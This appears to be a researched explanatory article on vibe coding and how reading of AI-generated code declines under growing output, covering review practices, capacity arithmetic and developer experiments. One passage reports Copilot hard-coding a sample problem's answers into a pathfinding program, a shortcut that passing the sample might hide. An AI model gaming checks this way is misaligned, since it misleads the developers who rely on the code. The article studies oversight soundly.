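# Vibe coding and the decline of line-by-line human review of AI-generated code

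## Vibe coding and the review practice it departs from

In vibe coding, a person tells an AI system in ordinary language what a program should do, then runs the result and checks whether it works, without reading the code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, coined the term in February 2025 to describe how he worked on weekend projects. Some professional programmers have since adopted all or part of the practice for software that other people depend on.

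Vibe coding breaks with the decades-old practice of having a second person on a software team inspect a change before it enters a shared program. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, traces this practice to 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM published a formal procedure for inspecting code, and calls code review the dominant human quality gate in the field. It is hard to find out whether people still read the code when an AI system writes it, because software teams record approvals but not whether anyone read the change.

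### From prompt to merge

Suppose a programmer at an online shop wants to let customers enter a discount code at checkout. She types the request to a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself to complete a programming task. The agent searches the shop's code, changes four files, runs the tests and fixes whatever fails. Her screen then shows a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. The added lines count as agent-written code whether or not anyone reads them.

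She can now read the finished change for the first time. If she reads the diff before passing it on, she is doing an author's check, although "author" is now a loose word for someone who wrote a one-sentence request. She can also press the button that accepts everything. The project's history will usually look the same whether or not she read the diff.

She then saves the change as a commit. According to the glossary of GitHub, which hosts much of the world's shared code, each commit gets a unique ID that links the changes to who made them and when. To bring her commit into the code that the whole team uses, she opens a pull request, which submits the change for checking. Programs usually run the tests again here. A colleague may then open the same diff, which is the other point at which a person can read it. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, the colleague can comment, request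 changes, or approve, which signals that the change is ready to merge. Merging makes the change part of the shared code, and it then goes out to the shop's customers.

A human review is a recorded review of a pull request by a person other than its author. An automated review is one done by an AI system or another program. An author's check can be hard to tell apart from a human review, because an agent may open the pull request from its own account, and the record may then list the programmer who prompted it as the reviewer. A lot of code also skips most of the sequence. Someone who works alone can commit directly to the main version of a program without a pull request.

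### What review is for

Fagan's inspections were long meetings in which a group went through code line by line. Most teams found them too slow, and a lighter practice replaced them. Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013) defines this practice as informal, regular, and carried out in a software tool. They watched 17 people at Microsoft review code, sorted 570 review comments by content, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top motive for review, but only a small proportion of the comments were about defects, and those mostly concerned small, low-level slips in logic. Teams also gained a second person who understood the code, a better idea of what colleagues were changing, and sometimes a different solution to the problem. Bacchelli and Bird found that all of these outcomes depended on the reviewer understanding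 the change.

Review also helps establish who is responsible for a piece of code. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) lists shared ownership among the benefits of review, along with a record of why the code is the way it is. The approval adds a reviewer's name to the author's name on the commit. Even Monperrus, who wants to end compulsory human review for most changes, would keep human approval for regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable.

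He argues against the rest on the grounds that agents can meet every goal of review with less effort, and that people who review agent-written code end up rubber-stamping it because the code looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny takes too much effort. This is a position paper with no new data. For the rubber-stamping claim, it cites work by Czerwonka and colleagues on reviews at Microsoft. That work predates coding agents, so the claim is better treated as a hypothesis about what reviewers now do than as a finding.

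When a language model writes the code, review also lets a person stop bad output before it takes effect, whether the fault is a mistake, an instruction planted by an outsider, or something nobody asked for. A chat answer has little effect until somebody reads it and acts on it, but a computer will execute code whether or not anyone has read it. A person can likewise stop a payment or an email that an AI system prepares by reading it first. Without a reader, bad output has to be stopped by a test, another program, or a limit on what the output can reach. Coding agents further weaken the check because they run commands while they work, before there is a finished diff to read.

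### Karpathy's post and Willison's objection

Karpathy published his post on X on 2 February 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied it in full onto his blog. It reads as a description of Karpathy's own habits. He spoke his requests to Composer, the AI assistant in the code editor Cursor, and asked for things as small as halving the padding on a sidebar because he was too lazy to find the line himself. "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore," he wrote. He pasted error messages back without comment, which usually fixed the problem. When it did not, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. The code had grown past what he normally understood, and he would have had to read it for a while to follow it.

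Karpathy had stopped reviewing the code himself, and the post mentions no colleague who might have reviewed it instead. He called the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", and nothing in the post recommends it for a product with users. *Vibe Coding*, a research review by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), reports that the post received about 4.5 million views and that the practice had been building since at least late 2024. Karpathy named the practice more than he started it. A year later he called the post "a shower of thoughts throwaway tweet".

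Within weeks, Willison objected to how people were using the term, though he liked the practice. In comments for a journalist, which he reprinted in *Will the future of software development run on vibes?* (Willison, 2025), he held that a person who had reviewed, tested and understood every line a model wrote was using the model "as a typing assistant". Two weeks later, *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (Willison, 2025) set a stricter standard. It held that code a person has reviewed, tested thoroughly and could explain to somebody else is software development, regardless of the model's part in it. Willison would not commit code that he could not explain.

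This definition depends on what the person does with the code after it is written, not on how much of it the model wrote. A program can be ordinary software development even if a model wrote every line, and accepting a single short function unread can be vibe coding.

Willison had by then published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments, and he wanted beginners to try vibe coding too, as long as the stakes were low and they were careful with passwords, private data and any service that bills by use. For complete beginners he recommended a sandbox, a closed environment where a program cannot reach other sites or do damage outside it. He also saw that Karpathy's limit might not hold, because people face pressure to put a prototype into production once it works well enough.

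People came to use the term more broadly than either of them intended. Willison was already complaining in March 2025 that people applied it to all code written with AI help. That November, Collins Dictionary made it the word of the year, and the definition reported by Euronews (2025) covers any use of AI, prompted in natural language, to assist with writing code, whether or not anyone reads the result. Gutowska's article for IBM, *What is agentic engineering?* (2026), also leaves reading out, defining vibe coding as prompting AI tools to generate code instead of writing it by hand. In *Agentic Engineering*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) complained that it had become a "suitcase term" for everything from a weekend hack to disciplined work with agents under human oversight. The SWE-chat study of coding sessions defines it by who wrote the lines. A figure for how many developers "vibe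 code" therefore means little unless we know which definition they had in mind. Michels and colleagues keep to Willison's boundary, the only one of these that helps answer a question about reading.

Gutowska credits Karpathy with the name "agentic engineering" for the disciplined end of the range. Willison adopted the term for professional work with agents. In May 2026, however, he reported in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (Willison, 2026) that he no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, even for production, because they had become reliable on routine jobs. If he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for standard web code with tests and documentation, he expected it to be right and did not review it.

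Willison defended leaving some of Claude Code's output unread by comparing it to work at a large company, where an engineer uses another team's image-resizing service and reads its code only if something breaks. He acknowledged that a team, unlike Claude Code, has a reputation to lose and can be held accountable. He feared a "normalization of deviance", in which each unread change that turns out well makes him more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment. This is one programmer's account of his own work, but he had distinguished most clearly between vibe coding and reviewed programming, and some of his own production code had drifted towards vibe coding. In another entry, Willison (2026) treats reading every line as only one of several ways to verify a change, and says it was never the most effective.

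### How the thing to be read grew

Changes in programming tools are part of the explanation. Michels and colleagues begin their history with IntelliSense, a 1996 Microsoft feature that suggested the names of available functions as a programmer typed. GitHub Copilot, which reached its first users in June 2021 and general release a year later, used a language model to suggest the next line or the next several. Programmers read each suggestion to decide whether to keep it, so reading was nearly part of typing. From 2023, the editor Cursor let programmers describe a change in conversation instead. The model then proposed a block of new code, perhaps in more than one file, for them to review before applying it.

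The agents of 2024 and 2025 took on whole tasks. They read the project, edited files, ran tests and tried again until they finished or got stuck. The user then received a diff that could span many files, without having watched any of the changes being made. Such tools can ask the user to confirm each step, but they also commonly have an auto-approve setting that lets the agent act without asking. Developers later began running several agents at once. In the most extreme account that Michels and colleagues found, the developer Peter Steinberger described running about one hundred agents on a single codebase without stopping to read the code or follow individual tasks. He later announced that he was joining OpenAI, and Michels and colleagues advise reading his later material with that interest in mind. Willison's own example is more modest. He imagines a programmer going from 200 lines a day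 to 2,000. Although this is not a measurement, a tenfold rise would be enough to strain a process built around a few hundred lines a day, because people read code slowly.

### Reading, approval and the approval step

Three questions about a code change are easy to confuse: whether a person read the code, whether a person approved it, and whether the project had an approval step.

GitHub's settings allow projects to differ widely in how much review they require. GitHub's *Require pull requests without requiring reviews* (2021) describes an option that makes every change to a project's main code go through a pull request without requiring anyone to review it. Some teams want the pull request only for tracking or to trigger automatic tests. A project that wants approvals has to turn that requirement on, and GitHub's *About protected branches* says that by default the rule does not bind administrators.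 When someone approves a change, GitHub stores the state of the diff at that moment, so a team can later establish exactly which lines the reviewer approved, but not whether the reviewer looked at them.

A project's approval rules don't show how carefully its code is read. A lone programmer may read every line of a project that has no approval step, while a programmer at a bank where approval is required may approve three thousand lines within a minute. An administrator at the bank may bypass that requirement and merge a change after reading it carefully or not at all.

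Researchers who study code review from records have to infer how closely anyone read the code. A substantive review is a human review with at least one written comment. The comment is fair evidence that the reviewer looked at something, but it may say only "looks good", and a remark about line 12 is no evidence that the reviewer read line 400. A silent approval is a human approval with no written comment, and it may follow an hour of close reading or none. Review coverage is the share of pull requests that receive at least one human review. It can be high in a project where hardly anyone reads the code, and it leaves out all the code that never went through a pull request. The author's check leaves the least evidence. To learn whether it happened, researchers have to watch programmers at work, log what they do in their tools, or ask them.

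## How much code a person can read

Project records don't show whether a reviewer read a change, but reading speeds can be used to calculate when a team could not have read all of its changes. Researchers have measured these speeds since the 1970s, using code that people wrote.

### Reading speeds before AI

In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, Fagan allowed 125 lines an hour for each person to prepare alone and 150 lines an hour for the meeting where the group looked for errors. These rates were for systems programming, the code that runs the machine itself. He recommended a team of four: a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. He limited sessions to two hours because most teams then began to find fewer errors, but he accepted two sessions a day. At these rates, inspecting a thousand lines took each person almost 15 hours, or about 59 person-hours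 for the team, not including time to correct errors.

Inspections of business software went faster. At the insurer Aetna, three to five people inspected a program of 4,439 statements, covering 709 statements an hour in preparation and 539 in the meeting. Inspections of the design and code found 82% of the errors discovered by the end of six months' use, and testing found the rest. Fagan offered his results as illustrations of what inspection could achieve and didn't claim they were typical. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies*, a 2013 paper, reports a rate of about 630 lines an hour. It attributes the high rate partly to counting blank lines and comments, and partly to checklists that directed inspectors to some parts of the code and let them move quickly through others.

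People who read code faster find fewer errors per line. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), which borrows from research on code, reports measurements that Russell published in 1991. Inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines when they worked at 150 lines an hour, in 1.5% at 450, and in 0.8% at 750. They therefore found between five and seven errors an hour at all three speeds. If the code was equally faulty throughout, the fastest inspectors missed nearly four in five of the errors that the slowest would have found.

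The most quoted speed limits for code review come from a study at Cisco, finished in 2006 by SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. According to SmartBear's account in CM Crossroads, 50 developers used its tool for ten months to review every change to Cisco's conferencing software. The tool logged the lines, hours and defects for 2,500 reviews. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines, and SmartBear set 400 lines as the most anyone should review at once. It advised reviewing no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for 60 to 90 minutes at most. It concluded that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

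SmartBear had a product to sell, and the study had no control group. In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley went through the full chapter and found further reasons for caution. The tool's defect counts were unreliable, so SmartBear recounted defects from the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. Reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. But stopping to describe each defect slows reviewers down, so some of the link between slow reading and more defects would appear even if speed made no difference to how many they found. Conley also reports that 94% of reviews turned up fewer than 20 defects an hour regardless of the size of the change, which fits Russell's figures. The safest reading of both studies is that reviewers find a limited number of defects in an hour, so giving them more code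 to read in that time means they find fewer per line.

Google's reviewers worked well below these speeds. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, analysed logs of about 9 million changes that Google staff reviewed between January 2014 and July 2016. Google strongly encouraged small changes, and the median change was 24 lines long and had one reviewer. The median review took less than four hours to complete, and the median reviewer handled four changes a week. The researchers estimated from five weeks of activity in the review tool and other programs that developers spent a median of 2.6 hours a week reviewing, and a mean of 3.2. Four changes of 24 lines in 2.6 hours comes to about 37 lines an hour, although medians do not multiply exactly. At that rate, reviewers had enough time to read their colleagues' changes, look at the surrounding code and write comments.

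A limited search found no later study that measured lines per hour on AI-generated code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest, an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 practitioners reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Some passages were labelled as AI-generated, although people had written all of the code. Participants looked longer at passages with the label, spending an extra 15 seconds (60%) on one 25-line passage. Their eyes did not move across the code in smaller steps, which the researchers would have taken as a sign of more thorough reading. The timings cover only the moments when the eyes rested on a passage, so they can't be converted into lines per hour. If anything, they suggest that people would read code more slowly if they knew AI had written it.

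### The capacity limit

The number of lines that a team can read in a day is the number of reviewers, times the hours that each spends reviewing, times the lines that each reads in an hour. The number of lines waiting for them is the number of authors times the lines that each changes. Dividing the first by the second gives an upper limit:

share of changed lines read ≤ (reviewers × review hours × lines per hour) ÷ (authors × lines changed)

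A result above 1 means the team has time to spare. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each change 200 lines a day and spend one hour a day reviewing colleagues' code at 300 lines an hour. The team produces 2,000 lines a day and can read 3,000. If coding agents triple its output to 6,000 lines and nothing else changes, the team can read at most half of them.

The share of the code that the same ten people could read depends heavily on their reading speed. The table below shows the largest share they could read in an hour each. The last column is for the tenfold rise that Willison imagined.

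| Lines read per hour | 2,000 lines a day | 6,000 lines a day | 20,000 lines a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (Fagan's meetings) | 75% | 25% | 7.5% |
| 300 (the example) | 100% | 50% | 15% |
| 500 (SmartBear's upper limit) | 100% | 83% | 25% |

Real teams will usually fall short of these shares. The formula assumes that one reader per line is enough, that nobody needs to reread a change after the author corrects it, and that the work is spread evenly. It also counts every line equally, although a team may reasonably skip some, such as those in files that a program generates from other files.

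An hour of review a day may be optimistic. At Google's mean of 3.2 hours a week, the ten reviewers would review 1,920 lines a day and fall slightly behind even before their output grew. *ReviewRanker* (2023) cites earlier research that found an average of four hours a week for Microsoft developers and five for open-source developers. Only the open-source figure amounts to the hour a day used in the example. Open-source projects may also have many more authors than reviewers. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) describes reviewers' time and expertise as a finite shared resource, which volunteers often provide in open source.

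The strongest objection to the calculation is that people could review for longer. If each developer reviewed for two hours a day, the team would cover the 6,000 lines. Four hours, the most that Fagan's schedule allowed, would cover 12,000. A team that triples its output and reads half of it has therefore chosen to spend its time on something else. At 20,000 lines a day, the team has almost no such choice, because each developer would have to read for six hours and forty minutes.

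Some of the extra hours could come from the time that AI saves. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which programming took 91% longer without a language model than with one, so using the model cut the time by almost half. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that writing and testing code make up 25 to 35% of software development work. In an eight-hour day that is two to three hours, and halving it would free roughly the extra hour that each developer in the example needs. But if developers spend that hour prompting an agent for more code, they will have more to read and no extra time to read it.

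### Why queues grow before the limit

Delays build up before a team reaches its limit. Changes arrive unevenly, some take much longer to review than others, and a reviewer's free hour on Monday cannot be saved for a rush on Thursday. A standard model from queueing theory shows how quickly the waiting grows. It assumes a single reviewer who takes changes in order, with random arrivals and review times that vary randomly around an average. If u is the share of the available review time that is in use, then:

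average wait before a review starts = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Assume again, for illustration, that an average review takes 20 minutes. In the original example, the team uses two-thirds of its capacity, and a change waits for 40 minutes of reviewing time. If output rises by 35%, the team uses 90% of its capacity and the wait becomes 180 minutes, four and a half times as long, even though the team can still, on average, read everything. At 95% of capacity, the wait is 380 minutes. A person who reviews for one hour a day needs about three working days to complete 180 minutes of review and more than six to complete 380.

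Ten reviewers who share one queue do better because whoever is free takes the next change. Waiting time stays low at higher loads, then climbs in the same way. Above the limit, the model has no average waiting time because the backlog keeps growing. If 6,000 lines arrive each day and the team reviews 3,000, it has 30,000 unread lines after ten working days.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* makes the same argument for whole companies. It predicts that unreviewed pull requests will pile up and absorb the time developers save by generating code faster. The argument applies the theory of constraints, a management theory that says speeding up one step does not speed up a process if a slower step follows it. The prediction is theoretical, and a company can avoid the backlog by requiring less review.

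### What gives way

If reviewers do not get more hours, the team can let changes wait. The delay is easy to see in the records and annoys everyone who is waiting. The team can also let some changes through without human review, or produce less code, for instance by limiting the size of pull requests or the number of agents each developer runs. Limiting output this way keeps the reading manageable but gives up some of the code the agents were meant to provide.

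The remaining option is to read less closely. At 600 lines an hour, the ten reviewers in the example would get through all 6,000 lines in their hour a day. If Russell's figures apply, they would find about as many errors in that hour as at 300 lines an hour, but would miss more because they would be covering twice as much code. The project would still show full review coverage, and a reviewer can speed up without asking permission. Reviewers are therefore likely to give up close reading first, though this is an inference from the incentives and nobody has measured it directly.

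*AI Slop and the Software Commons* adds that generated code tends to look correct, which makes defects easier to miss under time pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that output rose in leading open-source AI projects while human review comments per line fell. Shallower reading could explain the fall in comments, but so could better code or reviewers leaving routine remarks to automated review.

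### Why people check less when a system is usually right

Reviewers with plenty of time may still stop reading closely. People can check an automated system less than they should because it is usually right. Researchers who study how people work with machines, including Parasuraman and Manzey, call this automation complacency.

Suppose an agent writes ten changes a day and two of them contain a serious fault. A careful reviewer finds a fault in one of every five changes on average, so she has good reason to keep reading. A better agent then writes a hundred changes a day, still with two faulty ones, and she has to read about fifty to find a fault. Each review takes as much effort as before but is ten times less likely to reveal a fault. Each time she finds nothing, she has another reason to think she could have skipped the review, which is the "normalization of deviance" that Willison feared.

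A reviewer with limited time is right to pay less attention to changes that are less likely to be faulty and more to those where faults are more likely or more harmful. She becomes complacent when her attention falls faster than the risk does. She can easily misjudge the risk, because a fault she did not look for may take months to appear, and until then she will count the change as a success.

People who stop checking code may also get worse at it. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Bainbridge argued in 1983 that more automation can make a system harder to oversee, notably because the people in charge lose their mental skills. A programmer who rarely writes or reads code will be less prepared when a change needs a careful look. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers'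 understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code. If this loss persists in ordinary work, the reading speed in the capacity formula will fall while the amount of code rises.

Participants in the eye-tracking experiment looked longer at code labeled as AI-generated. This shows how people react to a label in a laboratory, but it doesn't rule out complacency, which would take weeks or months of reliable output to develop. Each participant reviewed only four files in a session of about an hour, and the researchers had planted faults in all four, so nobody saw a long run of good results that could build trust. One test manager, however, said they trusted AI-generated code more than human code and would not look at it closely unless they had time to spare.

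Complacency also depends on accountability. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on the automation. A team could apply this by asking the approver to explain a change. Bodkin and colleagues propose something similar for AI laboratories. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of work, without AI help, and development of that work would stop if nobody could explain it.

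### Light review before coding agents

Reviewers approved changes quickly, with little comment, long before coding agents existed. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues found that most changes received no comment other than the approval itself. They also surveyed 44 engineers about a change that a colleague had recently reviewed, and only two said the comments had found a bug. All 44 still considered code review at Google valuable. At Cisco, according to Conley, 61% of the sampled reviews found no defect. The study counted any code change prompted by the review as a defect.

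Most of the defects reviewers found were minor. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius sorted 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three-quarters did not affect the software's visible behavior, and fixing them made the code easier to understand or change. Monperrus, citing the study of Microsoft by Czerwonka and colleagues, writes that reviews there did not find deep logic errors. The 2024 research survey *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* reports that files with a history of defects often got less rigorous review than files without one, and that only about 1% of review comments dealt with security.

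Even if reviewers approve most agent-written pull requests without comment, that alone doesn't show that review has declined, because most changes at Google were already approved that way ten years ago. Showing a decline requires the same measure from before and after agents came into use, preferably from the same project.

A review without comments doesn't prove that nobody read the code. Google's developers spent hours each week on reviews that mostly ended without a comment, and their changes were small enough to read in full in that time. A reviewer who understands a 24-line change and finds nothing wrong with it has little to write. A lack of comments on a 2,000-line change would be much weaker evidence that the reviewer had read it all, because that would take almost seven hours at 300 lines an hour.

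Light review also had an implicit safeguard, because the author had usually written the code by hand or at least worked through it closely enough to make it run. When a reviewer at Google quickly approved a change, one person had already thought about most of its lines. If a developer accepts an agent's diff unread and a colleague then approves it at a glance, no person has read the code.

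## Experiments on how developers check generated code

Researchers can study how developers check generated code by setting them a task, recording their screens, tracking their eyes, and planting faults to see who finds them. The most detailed recordings of experienced developers at work come from a randomised trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

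### METR's trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to complete 246 real tasks in open-source projects. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The researchers randomly chose whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, developers mostly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models available.

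Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

In METR's study, developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations, not counting three developers who used their own subscriptions. When they rejected one, they either tried a different prompt or gave up and restored the old code. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

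METR's staff watched screen recordings and labelled each activity to within about ten seconds. When AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task, which was roughly the average length in the trial. At a reading speed of 300 lines an hour, a developer could read about 55 lines in that time, and fewer if she spent some of it on corrections.

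Reading every line was therefore possible if the AI wrote little at a time or the developers read quickly. The developers may also have overstated how much they read, since they misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. The screen recordings aren't enough to resolve this, because they show which file a developer had open but not where the developer looked.

These developers had good reasons to read carefully. They knew their projects well, the AI was often wrong, and a colleague would usually review the pull request before it was merged. Becker and colleagues also note that people who rely heavily on AI may have been less likely to take part. The trial is best read as evidence about careful programmers using the tools of early 2025, who discarded more than half of what the tools produced. Even so, there was more code to review when AI was allowed, because developers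 produced 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take.

### Why the follow-up was hard to interpret

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) warned that the results were an unreliable guide to AI's effect on productivity. With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

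The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The study required them to do about half their tasks without it, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others.

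The experiment therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a speedup of about 20% after adjusting for differences between tasks and between developers. Its author deliberately chose values that favour a high speedup and does not present the figure as a best guess.

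METR's follow-up post describes how some developers had begun doing unrelated things while an agent worked on a task, which made it hard for them to report how long each task took. The post gives no new figures for how much output developers accepted or read. It is unknown whether those who worked this way read the finished diff as carefully as developers said they read AI-generated code in early 2025.

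### Where people look

In a 2026 eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, practitioners looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated, but not in finer detail. Interviews after the session showed that participants were poor judges of their own reviewing. Twenty of the 32 said the label had not changed their approach, but they still tended to pause at the labelled passages. Many participants said they had reviewed labelled code more thoroughly, but the eye-tracking data showed only that they had spent longer on it.

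The other 12 changed what they looked for. Participants who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and paid more attention to readability and style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. A reviewer who misjudges an AI system's weak points may therefore look for the wrong kind of fault.

Each label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it. Some treated it as a requirement, looking back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. Others used it as documentation to understand what the code was for. Checking code against a prompt can reveal that a program does the wrong thing, but it is less useful for finding faults the prompt doesn't mention, such as a missing security check.

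Khojah and colleagues did not score whether participants found the planted faults, so it is unclear from their results whether the extra looking helped catch any. They also left out tests so that participants would have to rely on reading the code. They cite an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when the patch was labeled as machine-written. In ordinary work, where tests are usually available, an AI label could therefore lead reviewers to read less of the code instead of more.

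*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured what people missed. The researchers gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java projects containing faulty code from an early version of GitHub Copilot. Participants had 20 minutes to check and repair the code in each project, and could use Copilot to help. The researchers told half of them that Copilot had written the code and did not tell the rest where it came from.

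Participants who knew that an AI system had written the code fixed 57.7% of the bugs and the others fixed 44.6%, a difference that was just statistically significant. The informed group still left about two in five bugs unfixed, even though their only job was to check and repair the code. They may have found some of those bugs without knowing how to fix them, since the score did not separate finding a bug from fixing it.

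Some of the faults looked obvious once a person understood the code. In one program, Copilot had given a lion feathers. In another, which was supposed to calculate a path through a grid, it had written the answers to the sample problem into the code. Running that program on the same sample might not reveal the shortcut, but several participants noticed the strange numbers while reading the code and wondered what they meant.

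Participants often looked back and forth between the code and its comments, many of which were the prompts given to Copilot. They also relied heavily on running the program, which they did about three times as often as they used a debugger, a tool for stepping through code to see what each part does.

Of the 14 people who had not been told about Copilot, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised an AI system had written the code. *GazeCopilot* (2025) calls the result an example of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. That explanation doesn't fit the design well, because most of the less successful group did not know that an AI had written the code. A simpler explanation is that knowing the code came from Copilot made people more suspicious. Informed participants also searched more and reported a heavier mental workload.

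Estimates of how long developers spend checking generated code depend partly on what researchers count. Mozannar and colleagues studied 21 developers' sessions with Copilot and found that thinking about suggestions, verifying them, testing, debugging and editing took 38% of the time, according to Tang and colleagues. METR's figure is 9%, but METR counted testing and debugging separately, so the difference is not evidence that checking fell.

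### Planted bugs and missed security flaws

Modern models usually solve beginners' exercises correctly, which gives students little reason to inspect the answers. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding bugs to correct code. They studied 917 students in an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland in the second semester of 2025. Students described a program in ordinary language, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the code. If the code passed hidden tests, the system prompted the model to add a realistic bug and showed students the broken version instead.

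The system tried to insert a bug into every correct answer, so students could rarely finish an exercise by prompting alone. Across 2,636 sessions, students edited the code by hand more often after a planted bug than after a failure caused by their own prompt, and their next attempt was also more likely to succeed. After a failure caused by their prompt, they more often clarified the request or added a missing condition.

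Beginners can evidently repair code that is almost right when they know something is wrong with it. The researchers had warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully. When a student ran the code, a failed test confirmed that it contained a bug. The results therefore show how well people repair code after a warning, but not how many students would have noticed the bug if the tests had passed.

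Security flaws often go unnoticed because a program can do everything its user asked and still be open to attack. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports on 14 coding sessions with AI assistants in which the generated code had security problems that nobody had pointed out. Only two participants caught any. One immediately saw that code for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the request, so an attacker could impersonate someone else by changing the request. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns, and it mentioned attacks that flood a service with traffic.

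Only the first of these two found a flaw by examining the code. The other 12 participants either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. Fourteen sessions are too few to estimate how common this is among developers, but they show that people can work with generated code, and even approve of it, without asking whether it is safe.

Researchers had found similar misplaced confidence among users of the first generation of coding assistants. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks, such as encrypting text. Some could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, a model from before ChatGPT, and the rest worked without one. According to the summary in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), participants with the assistant wrote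 significantly less secure code and often rated their insecure solutions as secure.

The study's measurements of the security of AI-generated code are now mainly of historical interest, because the models have changed so much. Its finding about confidence could hold up longer, since better models don't necessarily make people better at judging code. That finding also suggests that asking developers whether they have checked code for security is a poor substitute for testing whether they can find a flaw.

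### Whether others can maintain the code

Code with no obvious fault can still cause trouble later if other developers struggle to change it. Borg and colleagues studied this problem in *Echoes of AI* (2025), a two-stage experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first stage, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants of the time and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned the resulting programs to new participants, who developed them further without AI.

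The second group worked slightly faster on code written with AI, and that code scored slightly higher on an automated measure of quality, but neither difference was statistically significant overall. The experiment therefore found no sign that AI assistance made code harder to maintain, which counts against the view that it inevitably produces code other people cannot work with.

The experiment, however, compared code written with and without AI. It did not compare read and unread generated code, and the first participants were free to read and correct what the assistant wrote. It also covered only one feature and one later round of changes. A program that grows for months through unread additions might become harder to maintain even if each addition looks reasonable by itself.

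### Whether the author understands the code

Shen and Tamkin found the loss of understanding in a trial for Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). The trial included 52 engineers, mostly junior, who had used Python at least weekly for a year or more. They were asked to complete tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once, which was new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and everyone took a quiz without AI afterwards.

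The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group that coded by hand. The largest gap was on questions about debugging, a skill people need to check generated code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Participants who handed the whole task to the assistant generally scored poorly, while those who asked it to explain ideas or the code it had written did better. Access to the assistant was randomly assigned, but participants chose how to use it, so the better scores may reflect the kind of people who chose to ask questions. The groups compared were also small. The comparison gives some support to the idea that people can use AI and still understand what it produces if they make an effort to.

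This is compatible with what Borg and colleagues found, because generated code can be clear enough for a newcomer to change even if the developer who requested it learned little. But that developer's understanding still matters when they check the code. The quiz measured understanding immediately after a short task, and did not test whether engineers who use AI every day become worse at reviewing code over several years.

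### Reading without an audience

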